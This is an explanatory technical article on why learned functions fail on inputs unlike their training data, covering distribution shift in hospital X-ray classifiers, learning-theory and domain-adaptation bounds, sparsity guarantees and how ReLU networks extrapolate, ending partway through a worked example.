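# Why Learned Functions Fail on Inputs Unlike Their Training Data

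## What counts as an input unlike the training data

In machine learning, a person supplies examples and a procedure fits a function to them, so nobody has to write the program's rules by hand. Today the function is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs are good on the training examples. Generalisation is how well the resulting function does on inputs it was not trained on. The function typically does well on new inputs of the same sort as the training examples and often much worse on inputs of another sort, and skill at one task may bring little skill at a task that does not resemble it. Explaining why requires a usable definition of "the same sort". Several definitions exist, and they classify some ordinary cases differently.

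### Supervised learning and reinforcement learning

In supervised learning every example is a pair: an input x and a label y, the correct answer. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from American hospital systems, among them Mount Sinai Hospital and the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The input is an image, and the label records whether the written report on that image indicated pneumonia. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. Theirs was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training lowers the average loss over the N examples,

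$$L(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

by gradient descent: work out from a small batch of examples how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, move every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeat. Only the N training examples appear in the formula. To learn how the network would do on other people's scans, Zech and colleagues kept back a fifth of the patients at each of these two hospitals as a test set.

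Reinforcement learning has no labels. In the outline that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives, an agent observes the state s of its environment, chooses an action a by its policy π (the function from what it observes to what it does), and receives a reward R(s, a). Training looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward,

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0, \pi\right].$$

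A program learning a video game receives the screen as its state, presses buttons and collects points, but no one tells it which button was right. Its expected score is an average over sequences of states that depend partly on its policy, the rule it uses to choose buttons. Changing the policy therefore changes the inputs, even if the game stays the same. An X-ray classifier, by contrast, normally has no influence on who comes in for a scan.

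### The training distribution and its support

Training and test examples are usually idealised as independent draws from one fixed probability distribution P(X, Y) over scans and labels, called the training distribution. This is the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption. If it holds, the average loss on held-out scans is a fair estimate of the loss on future ones. The formal guarantees of learning theory also start from this assumption. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) warn in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that when developers reuse the same test set over many rounds, information about it leaks into the design and the estimate becomes too optimistic.

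The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. If a hospital treats only adults, a baby's X-ray lies outside the support of its scans. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. Strictly, OOD describes where an input came from, so a scan of a 50-year-old from another hospital is OOD even if the first hospital could easily have produced one just like it. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution in use.

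### A classifier moves to a second hospital

Suppose the pneumonia classifier learned at Mount Sinai and now goes to work at the NIH. If anything at all may differ between the two places, then learning from the first is arguably pointless, as Castro and colleagues note, because performance at the second can be arbitrarily poor. In practice part of the distribution often stays put. The joint distribution splits in two ways,

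$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y),$$

and the standard kinds of shift are cases where one factor changes while its partner holds.

Covariate shift is a change in the frequency of inputs, P(X), while the relation P(Y | X) stays the same. Mount Sinai's patients averaged 63 years old and the NIH's 47, so a classifier trained at Mount Sinai would receive many more scans of younger patients at the NIH. If the same image still indicates the same diagnosis, the old rule is still correct, and a model flexible enough to have learned it needs no correction in principle. A less flexible model will have fitted the older patients more closely, making it less accurate on younger ones. The common fix is to retrain with each example weighted by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. This fails for inputs outside the training support, where the denominator is zero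 and there are no scans to reweight.

Label shift (prevalence shift, in medicine) is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, 34.2% of scans at Mount Sinai were labeled with pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. If only prevalence differs, sick lungs look the same at the NIH but are less common, which still changes the correct probability for an individual scan. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia are the background odds times a factor that depends only on how the image looks, so a scan that should get a probability of 50% at Mount Sinai should get about 2.3% at the NIH. Anyone who knows the new rate can rescale the outputs accordingly.

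The two sites evidently differed in more than prevalence, because the Mount Sinai network's AUC was 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at the NIH. A classifier's AUC is the chance that it scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing), so it does not depend on how many of each there are.

The relation between image and label can change as well. Mount Sinai's labels came from a text-reading program that the researchers fitted to 405 hand-labelled reports, while the NIH's came from a separate system with handcrafted rules. The same scan might therefore count as pneumonia under one system and not the other. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift. Unless assumptions can be made about what changed, they see no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or annotating again. This makes sense, because a model can't learn the second hospital's labelling conventions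 from the first hospital's data.

Which factor stays fixed depends partly on cause and effect. A biopsy result stands for a disease that shaped the image, so P(X | Y) should stay fixed when the disease becomes rarer. A radiologist's outline of a tumour on a scan is an effect of the image, so P(Y | X) should stay fixed when the patients change. New scanners are harder to classify. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) treats them as covariate shift, while Castro and colleagues put them in a separate category, acquisition shift, because the same anatomy now yields a different image. The separate category seems safer, since a blurrier picture of the same lung may no longer support the same diagnosis.

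An image can also be unlike the training data because the first hospital would almost never produce it. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital from the X-ray alone. It was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Two distributions that can be told apart this accurately barely overlap, so practically every NIH scan was an image that Mount Sinai would hardly ever produce. The Mount Sinai classifier still ranked NIH patients far better than chance, so the features that put an image outside the training distribution in this sense can be irrelevant to the diagnosis.

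Real moves mix the kinds together. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, took a mammogram classifier from Duke University to Emory University and went through the differences one by one:

- General Electric machines had taken 63 of Duke's 78 test images; every one of Emory's 103 came from a Hologic machine.
- 36 of the 78 Duke images showed malignant masses, against 27 of the 103 from Emory, where the patients were also younger.
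- A single radiologist had labelled the Duke masses, several radiologists the Emory ones.

The AUC for classifying the edges of the masses fell from 0.95 to 0.63. Two other models trained on the same data lost about as much, which suggests that the data caused the drop rather than any one model's design. The sample of 58 patients at Emory is too small to show how much each difference contributed.

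The kind of shift matters because each kind needs a different remedy. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) explains that rescaling for a new disease rate can make the probabilities worse when the scanner is what changed. The paper's procedure first estimates the disease rate among the new, unlabelled images, then resamples the old images to match it and compares the two sets again. If the difference disappears, the shift was in the disease rate; if some remains, the images themselves have changed. The changes this comparison can detect depend heavily on which features it uses. On 250 mammogram exams, a test on the classifier's outputs detected 25% of scanner changes, while tests on richer internal descriptions of the images detected at least 80%.

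A more sensitive monitor is not always more useful. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representation h of chest X-rays by a vector δ chosen so that Wδ = 0, where W is the matrix of the classifier's last layer. Since W(h + δ) = Wh, every output stayed the same. A monitor on the representation raised the alarm in all six such tests, and a monitor on the outputs raised it in none. Both were correct, because the inputs to the last layer had changed in a direction that does not affect the outputs.

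### Inside and outside in many dimensions

People often describe generalisation as interpolation, which means filling in between known points, rather than extrapolation, which means going beyond them. The distinction is clear on a line. If the training points run from 0 to 10, then 7 is inside their range and 12 is outside it. The natural extension to more dimensions is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points with non-negative weights that sum to one. In a plane, it is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

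*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows how poorly this picture applies in high dimensions. It starts from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100, the threshold is about 10^13 points. An X-ray at the resolution Zech and colleagues used has 50,176 pixels, for which the threshold would have about 7,500 digits. X-rays do not fill a ball evenly, so this figure is only illustrative.

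In many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is near its surface. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also makes this point. The outermost hundredth of a disc's radius holds 2% of its area, but in 500 dimensions the same shell holds over 99% of the volume. A new point is outside the hull of the training data if it lies beyond all the training points in even one direction, and there are a great many directions.

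Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network that describes each image with 512 numbers, and checked hull membership on random subsets of those numbers. With ten numbers, at least 90% of test images were inside the hull of the training images in all three collections. With thirty, only 14% of handwritten digits were inside, and 0% and 1% of the images in two collections of photographs. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* reports a similar result for pixels and for the features inside trained networks. These were ordinary test images, which networks classify well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership is no guide to generalisation, which seems right for the hull in the usual coordinates.

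A definition based on the support of the training distribution classifies some inputs differently. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) adopts one from earlier work by Xu and co-authors, in which extrapolation begins where test inputs fall outside that support. If the training points are scattered around a circle, their hull is a polygon with its corners on the circle, so a new point on the circle is outside the hull but inside the support. The centre is inside the hull but outside the support. Under this definition, new draws from the training distribution count as inside in any number of dimensions, which is surely what most people mean.

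Developers cannot observe the support of the training distribution. They have a finite sample and must guess which gaps in it are also gaps in the support. Support also does not reflect how likely an input is. A bell curve has non-zero density everywhere, so no value is outside its support. An anatomy that appears once in ten million scans is inside the support too, even though the training set may contain no example of it. Training coverage, meaning how much of the range of inputs met in use is represented in the training data, is often a more practical measure.

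Distance to the nearest training example is one way to measure coverage. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied to Balestriero and colleagues by compressing the 128 numbers in a network's last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. Eight dimensions or fewer were enough to keep the original accuracy, and in that space nearly all test images fell inside the hull. The same image can therefore be inside or outside depending on the coordinates. With 16 dimensions, about half the test images fell inside, so the two measures could be compared directly, and distance predicted errors better than hull membership did. These were small networks on two simple image collections, with test images from the training distribution, and the distances come from the network's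 own representation. The results don't show whether distance stays informative when a new scanner distorts that representation.

For large models that take in both images and text, finding out what the training data contained requires research of its own. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark of images meant to be unfamiliar to such models, estimates with 95% confidence that for at least 90% of open-source models, the overlap between its image set and the training corpora is no more than 5%. This estimate applies to the open models as a group and depends on access to their corpora.

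### From inputs to tasks

So far this section has considered one task and a distribution over its inputs. *Generalization in neural networks* (2022), a survey, places this case at the lower levels of an ordering that goes from new samples to new distributions and domains, and then to new tasks. A supervised task consists of a distribution over inputs, a set of possible labels and the relation between them. In reinforcement learning, a task consists of an environment, including how actions change its states, and a reward function. One can imagine a developer drawing a task from a distribution over tasks, then drawing examples within that task. The concepts of support and shift apply directly to the distribution over tasks. Sample size must again be counted in the right units, which here are tasks. A million X-rays labelled for pneumonia belong to a single task, so they are weak evidence about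 how a network would learn to find fractures. Few-shot meta-learning, which the survey covers, trains on many tasks so that a new one needs only a handful of examples.

Two tasks can share every input and still be dissimilar. Detecting pneumonia and identifying the hospital can both be done from the same X-rays, but the features that influenced hospital identification included the markers that show the left or right side of the body, which don't help detect pneumonia. In reinforcement learning, reversing the sign of every reward in a game leaves the screens identical but makes the best policy for the old game the worst possible policy for the new one.

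Tasks with very different inputs may still have a lot in common. Zech and colleagues started their X-ray networks from weights trained on everyday photographs, a common practice that shortens training. They also trained the networks on eight other diagnoses alongside pneumonia because they expected this to help. In the sense that matters here, two tasks are similar to the extent that what a network learns for one is useful for the other. This can be measured by transfer, the change in performance on one task caused by training on another, which can be positive or negative. Transfer depends on the network, the training method and the pair of tasks, so it does not give a fixed distance between tasks. There is also no list of all tasks and their probabilities that could be used to check whether a new task lies outside the support of the training distribution. Calling a task novel is therefore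 a judgement about what the training contained and which differences count.

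## Why low training error guarantees little about different inputs

Learning theory guarantees, under certain conditions, that a rule that fits its training examples will do well on new inputs. One condition is that the new inputs come from the training distribution, and the proof relies on this at an easily identified step.

### The classic sample bound

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) explains the guarantee with an example about men's build. Suppose "medium build" means a weight of 150 to 185 pounds and a height of 5'4" to 6'0", but the learner doesn't know these limits. It receives the weights and heights of men drawn at random from a distribution P, each with the correct label. On a graph of weight against height, the true rule is a rectangle. The learner guesses the smallest rectangle that contains every medium man in the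 sample. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so the learner can only be wrong about men in the gap between the two.

How many men does the learner need for an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ? Lay a strip along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, just wide enough to have probability ε/4. If the sample includes a man in every strip, the gap has a probability of at most ε. A random man misses a given strip with probability 1 − ε/4, so

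$$\Pr[\text{some strip is empty}] \le 4\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{4}\right)^m \le 4e^{-\epsilon m/4}.$$

This falls below δ once m reaches (4/ε) ln(4/δ). For an error of 5% with 95% confidence, 351 men are enough, whatever P is.

The proof uses ε/4 both as the share of future men who fall in the strip, which is how it measures error, and as the chance that a training example falls there. If future men come from another distribution, these two numbers can differ. Suppose half of them fall in a strip where the training distribution has no one. The factor (1 − ε/4)^m becomes (1 − 0)^m = 1, so no training example falls in the strip however many men the learner sees, and the error on future men can be 50%.

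The general theorem covers any hypothesis class, meaning the set of functions that a learning method can choose from, as long as its VC-dimension is finite. The VC-dimension d_VC is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line it is 2: an interval can pick out any subset of two points, but with three points it can't include the outer two and leave out the middle one. For rectangles in the plane it is 4. Blumer and colleagues prove that

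$$m \ge \max\left(\frac{4}{\epsilon}\log_2\frac{2}{\delta},\ \frac{8\,d_{\mathrm{VC}}}{\epsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\epsilon}\right)$$

examples suffice. In words: with that many examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every rule in the class with no mistakes on the sample has an error of at most ε on new draws from the same distribution. The general formula is looser than the direct argument (about 5,100 men instead of 351), but Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, prove that in the worst case no method can do with much less than d_VC/ε.

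The theorem is weak for modern networks even when the distribution stays the same. A network that can fit any labelling of its N training images has a VC dimension of at least N, so the formula requires more than N images. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) start from this gap but are more interested in a second one, which would remain even with unlimited data.

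### A perfect fit that is always wrong elsewhere

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image. Let x₁ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let x₂ be 0 if that pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The correct rule outputs x₁. Another rule outputs x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1.

| x₁ (animal) | x₂ (pixel) | Correct label | x₁ XOR x₂ | Seen in training? |
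|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The two rules agree on every training image, so both have zero training error, and a billion more images with a red pixel would not distinguish them. If the pixel is yellow in every test image, the XOR rule is wrong on all of them. The classic theorem still holds, because it covers new images from the training distribution, and the XOR rule labels those perfectly.

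The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this problem in 1946. In the version Aaronson and colleagues use, a thing is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald that anyone has examined supports "emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "emeralds are green". The date plays the part of the pixel: it has had one value in all the evidence so far. (*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 book, already had a section on Goodman's riddle.)

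Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the vocabulary. Let "bleen" mean blue until 2030 and green thereafter. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the contrived word, meaning grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter. The pixel example has the same symmetry. If z stands for x₁ XOR x₂, then x₁ equals z XOR x₂, so the correct rule is the more complicated one for a learner whose basic features are z and x₂.

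Knowing the training distribution, the test distribution, the sample and the hypothesis class is not enough to tell whether the learned rule will work. That also depends on the method's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it select one function over another when both fit the data. Finding out which rule gradient descent selects in practice requires experiments.

### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

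One way to get a guarantee back is to add a penalty for the difference between training and test. The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every rule h in the hypothesis class H,

$$\text{test error}(h) \le \text{training error}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda.$$

"Training error" here means the error on the whole training distribution, which a developer can estimate from held-out examples. The divergence d compares how often two rules in the class disagree in training and in the test:

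$$d = 2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\left|\Pr_{\text{train}}[h(x)\ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{\text{test}}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\right|.$$

It runs from 0 to 2. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of training and test error that any single rule in the class achieves. If λ is large, no rule in the class has both low training error and low test error.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. If h is wrong on a test input, then either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the test error of h is at most the test error of h* plus their rate of disagreement in the test. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in training by at most ½d. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement in training is at most the sum of their training errors. Since the training and test errors of h* sum to λ, the test error of h is at most its training error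 plus ½d plus λ.

In the pixel example, take h = x₁ and h' = x₁ XOR x₂. They disagree exactly where x₂ = 1, which has probability 0 in training and 1 in the test, so d = 2 × |0 − 1| = 2, the maximum. The training error is 0 for both rules, and λ = 0 because x₁ is right everywhere. The bound is therefore 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so the test error is at most 100%. This is the XOR rule's actual test error, but the bound is useless for the correct rule, whose test error is 0. Because d is one number for the whole class, the bound has to hold for the worst rule in the class. If the class contained only rules that read x₁, and cats and dogs were as common in the test as in training, d would be 0.

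The bound is just as uninformative for the pneumonia classifier that moved from Mount Sinai to the NIH. If the hypothesis class contains both the network that identified the hospital almost without error and a rule that always gives the same answer, then d is at least 1.998, because the two disagree on almost every scan from one hospital and almost none from the other. The bound therefore permits an error of nearly 100%, but the classifier still ranked NIH patients far better than chance.

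Developers can estimate the divergence without test labels, but not λ, which depends on labels from the test distribution. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates two dozen bounds or families of bounds, and about two thirds contain a term that can't be estimated.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that training a network to describe inputs from both places in a way that hides their origin, which makes d small, can't help if the best shared classifier is bad, and that hiding the origin can itself make it bad. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of scans had a pneumonia label, and at the NIH 1.2%. If the descriptions from the two hospitals have identical distributions, any classifier that uses them flags the same share p of scans at both. Its error is then at least |p − 0.342| at Mount Sinai and at least |p − 0.012| at the NIH, so the two errors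 sum to at least 0.33. Hiding the origin has therefore reduced d to zero but raised λ to at least 0.33. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound on the joint error of such methods.

### Why a cleverer learner does not help

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in general, no algorithm can avoid these penalties, even if it also sees unlabelled test inputs. In the pixel example, the correct label could always be x₁ in one world and always x₁ XOR x₂ in another, with the same labelled training images and unlabelled test images in both. Whatever a learner answers for an image with a yellow pixel is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates on such images therefore sum to 1 across the two worlds, so in at least one of them it does no better than random guessing.

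In both worlds, some rule in the class is right everywhere, so λ = 0, and no input changes its label, so the shift is a pure covariate shift. Both conditions are reassuring, but d is not small.

A small d is not enough without a small λ either. For example, suppose the training inputs are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, all labelled 0, and the test inputs are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on. The learner chooses among rules that output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Any two of these rules disagree on an interval, and every interval contains nearly equal shares of the training points and the test points, so d is close to 0. Covariate shift holds trivially because no point appears in both sets. But the test labels could all be 0 or all be 1, and the learner's data doesn't show which.

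Formally, for any learner and any sample sizes, the test inputs can be labelled in a way that is consistent with the assumptions but gives the learner an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. By the bound above, a small d and a small λ together suffice, but the covariate shift assumption can't replace either of them. Much of the practical work relies on this assumption, which fixes the label of each input but gives the learner no information about inputs it has never seen.

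Reweighting the training examples, the usual remedy for covariate shift, can also increase test error. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 up to 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 again above 0.9. Among rules that predict 1 below a single cut-off and 0 above it, the best fit has its cut-off at 0.7 and gets only the last tenth wrong. If every test input lies between 0.9 and 1, reweighting puts all the weight on that last tenth and moves the cut-off to 1. This reduces the test error from 100% to 0% if the test labels there match the training labels, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they have changed to 0. Telling which has happened requires labels from the test distribution.

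More data helps only up to a point. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But they also show that in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from the test distribution, which are often much cheaper to collect.

### When the test inputs are rare in training

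So far the trouble has come from inputs that training never includes. Inputs that are merely rare are a milder problem, and for these one can extend the classic theorem. Aaronson and colleagues do so with the weight ratio ρ, a measure from earlier work on domain adaptation:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \inf_{E:\ \Pr_{\text{test}}[E]\ge\epsilon}\ \frac{\Pr_{\text{train}}[E]}{\Pr_{\text{test}}[E]}.$$

Here E ranges over all sets of inputs that make up at least a share ε of the test distribution, and ρ is the smallest ratio of a set's share in training to its share in the test. Suppose one group of patients makes up 1% of the training scans and 50% of the test scans, and that the distribution of scans within the group, and within the rest, is the same in training and test. Then ρ is 0.01/0.50 = 0.02.

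Suppose a group makes up 1% of the training distribution and half of the test distribution. A rule that is wrong on a fifth of this group and right on everyone else has an error of 0.2% on the training distribution and 10% on the test distribution. Its chance of getting through 1,000 training examples without a mistake is 0.998^1000, or about 13.5%. If the two distributions were the same, a rule with a 10% test error would have practically no chance of doing so.

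In general, a rule with test error ε has a training error of at least ρε, so the old proof works with ρε in place of ε. The number of examples needed is then of order

$$\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}}}{\epsilon\rho}\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon\rho}.$$

With ρ = 0.02, the bound requires roughly 50 times as many examples, or somewhat more if we include the logarithm (about 80 times if ε and δ are both 5%).

*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) calls measures like d additive and measures like ρ multiplicative. The difference matters when deciding whether to collect more data. If d is 0.2, the earlier bound allows ten percentage points of extra error no matter how large the training set is. If ρ is 0.02, enough data brings the guaranteed error as low as desired, though the amount needed is large.

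When ρ = 0, the penalty is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. This happens in the yellow pixel example, where the test distribution contains only images with x₂ = 1 and the training distribution contains none. Aaronson and colleagues point out that ρ is also 0 for most of the shifts that people care about in practice.

### Ignoring the features that do not matter

But nobody expects a cat classifier to fail because of one yellow pixel. Aaronson and colleagues suggest this is because the correct rule doesn't use that pixel, and if the learned rule doesn't use it either, the pixel's colour can't affect the classification.

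To make this exact, describe each input by n features. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them. Let f be the true rule and h the learned one, both k-sparse, and let A be the set of features that at least one of them uses. The theorem states that with

$$m = \tilde{O}\left(\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}} + k\log n}{\epsilon}\right)$$

training examples (the tilde hides logarithmic factors), there is a high probability that every k-sparse rule h with no mistakes on the sample has an error of at most ε, both on the training distribution and on any test distribution in which the features in A are distributed as they were in training. All other features may change in any way at all. Here d_VC is the VC-dimension of the rules once the k features have been chosen, and k log n is the cost of not knowing which k features to choose. That cost is small. The X-rays from the previous section had 50,176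 pixels, and for a rule that reads ten of them k log n is only about 108.

The result holds because f and h use only features in A, so whether they disagree on an input depends only on those features. The features in A have the same distribution in training and in the test, so f and h disagree equally often in both. The classic theorem limits how often they disagree in training, so the same limit applies in the test.

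In the pixel example, setting k = 1 excludes the XOR rule, which uses two features. It allows the rule x₁, and the theorem guarantees that this rule carries over to the different inputs, even though d is 2 and ρ is 0. The same limit excludes grue, which depends on the date as well as on the object.

With k = 2, both rules are allowed, and they show why the training and test distributions must match on the features the learned rule uses as well as those the true rule uses. The true rule uses only x₁, whose distribution hasn't changed. If matching on x₁ were enough, the theorem would guarantee success for the XOR rule, which is wrong on every test image. But for the XOR rule, A also contains the pixel x₂, which did change, so the guarantee no longer applies. Two rules that fit the same data can therefore have guarantees for different sets of test distributions, and a developer would have to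 know which features a rule uses to know which distributions its guarantee covers.

Matching each feature separately isn't enough either, because A must match jointly. Suppose half the training images show dogs on grass and the other half show cats indoors. In the test set, half the images still show dogs and half still show grass, but the animal and the background are unrelated. The rule "grass means dog" makes no errors on the training set but is wrong on half of the test images. It uses one feature, as does the correct rule, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer the animal to the grass. A rule like this, which works on the training distribution because of a correlation that does not hold elsewhere, is called a shortcut.

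The theorem also extends to cases where the features in A match only approximately. If the weight ratio on those features is at least r, the required sample grows by a factor of about 1/r. If no rule in the class is perfect, the test error of the best-fitting rule is at most (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class. With opt at 2%, λ at 5% and r at 0.5, that is 14% plus ε. Computing this bound still requires test labels, because λ depends on them.

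Goodman would ask how the features were chosen. Aaronson and colleagues partly answer this with rules that depend on k directions in the input space, where each direction may mix all n features. This suits neural networks, whose first layer mixes features in this way. However, the penalty for searching is much larger because it grows like kn instead of k log n. For ten directions among the X-ray pixels, it is about 500,000 instead of 108. The mixing is also only linear, and no linear change of coordinates turns x₁ into x₁ XOR x₂, so the theorem still depends on a description of the world in which "green" is simpler than "grue".

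Aaronson and colleagues also tested sparsity on census data. They trained a linear classifier on 2024 survey answers from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested it on people in Texas. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of the 711 data columns the classifier used. The accuracies below are averages over people on both sides of the threshold.

| Columns used (approx.) | California, held out | Texas |
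|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the number of columns rose from 102 to 702, the classifier's accuracy hardly changed in California but fell by more than nine points in Texas. A developer with only the Californian test set would have seen no reason to prefer the smaller model. The drop began around when the classifier started to use columns that differed more between the states. Part of it may have occurred because some columns represented categories found only in California, which the researchers filled with zeros for Texas. They present the result as an association because they compared the columns one at a time and don't know which features the true rule uses.

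I think the theorem convincingly explains why irrelevant changes can be harmless, but not yet why deep networks generalise. It assumes that the learner returns a sparse rule but gives no algorithm for finding one, and Aaronson and colleagues list finding such an algorithm as an open problem. An image network takes in every pixel, and the theorem doesn't explain why gradient descent would find a function that ignores most of them. The theorem also doesn't cover changes to the relevant features. For example, a new scanner that blurs the lungs changes the part of the image that a good pneumonia classifier has to use.

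### Where models beat the bounds

The bounds in this section are upper limits on error, so a bound of 100% allows any error from 0% to 100%. The impossibility theorems describe the worst case. They show that each learner fails on some labelling, but the real world need not have that labelling. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues write that adaptation to new domains clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines. They saw the open problem as finding assumptions that explain this success.

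*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) discusses error bounds in scientific computing, which often add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions. If training inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1 in D dimensions, and test inputs fill one with sides of length 1 + s, that distance is of order s√D. In 100 dimensions, stretching each side by a tenth already gives a distance of order 1, and collecting more data does not reduce the penalty. The paper's experiments included a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and the equations of fluid flow. The distance was large in these experiments, but the error on the shifted inputs kept falling as the training set grew, though more slowly than the error on familiar inputs.

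Their explanation assumes that the function being learned is holomorphic, which means it is so smooth that a convergent power series describes it around every point. For suitable holomorphic functions, they prove that the error shrinks towards zero with more noise-free data for any test distribution inside a certain larger box, even one that lies entirely outside the training support. This is compatible with the impossibility theorems, which rely on two possible worlds that agree on the training inputs and differ elsewhere, because two holomorphic functions that agree throughout the training cube also agree beyond it, as far as both extend. Many equations in physics have holomorphic solutions. A yes-or-no label is not holomorphic, since it jumps from 0 to 1 at some boundary, though the probability of a label might vary smoothly.

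## What a neural network outputs beyond the range of its data

Learning theory does not determine what happens outside the training support, but a trained network still produces an output for every input. That output depends on the operations the network performs and the weights gradient descent finds. In small networks that predict a number, the outputs tend to continue in a straight line. Networks for images and text often drift towards the same constant output on unfamiliar inputs.

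### Why a ReLU network continues in a straight line

A unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the result. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. With a single number x as input and one hidden layer of n units, the whole network is

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \max(0,\ w_j x + b_j).$$

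Each term is flat on one side of x = −b_j/w_j and a sloping line on the other, so the sum consists of connected straight pieces with at most n corners. More layers give more pieces, and with several inputs the pieces are regions instead of segments, but there are still finitely many. Beyond the last corner, the output is a single straight line.

The last corner could still be very far away. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the output straightens out quickly. Pick a direction v from the origin and move out to the point tv. For any further step h > 0,

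$$\frac{f((t+h)v) - f(tv)}{h} \to \beta_v \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where the slope β_v depends on the direction and the training data. The difference from β_v shrinks at a rate of O(1/t), so going twice as far out roughly halves it.

The proof assumes two layers of weights, squared loss and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In this regime, the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scale, and gradient descent takes infinitesimal steps. The trained network's prediction is then a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training examples. For ReLU networks, the similarity function (the NTK itself) grows almost in proportion to t once t is large, so the prediction does too.

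Real networks are finite, so Xu and colleagues also tested more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings, using networks with two and four layers. For each combination, they chose 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to 100 outputs along each, from the edge of the training data out to ten times its range. More than 96% of the fits had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means a perfect line.

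### A parabola continued by its tangent

Suppose a ReLU network fits y = x² almost perfectly on [−1, 1] and then keeps the slope it has at the edge. The slope of x² at x = 1 is 2, so for x > 1 the network outputs 2x − 1.

| x | Network (2x − 1) | Truth (x²) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 19 | 100 | 81 |

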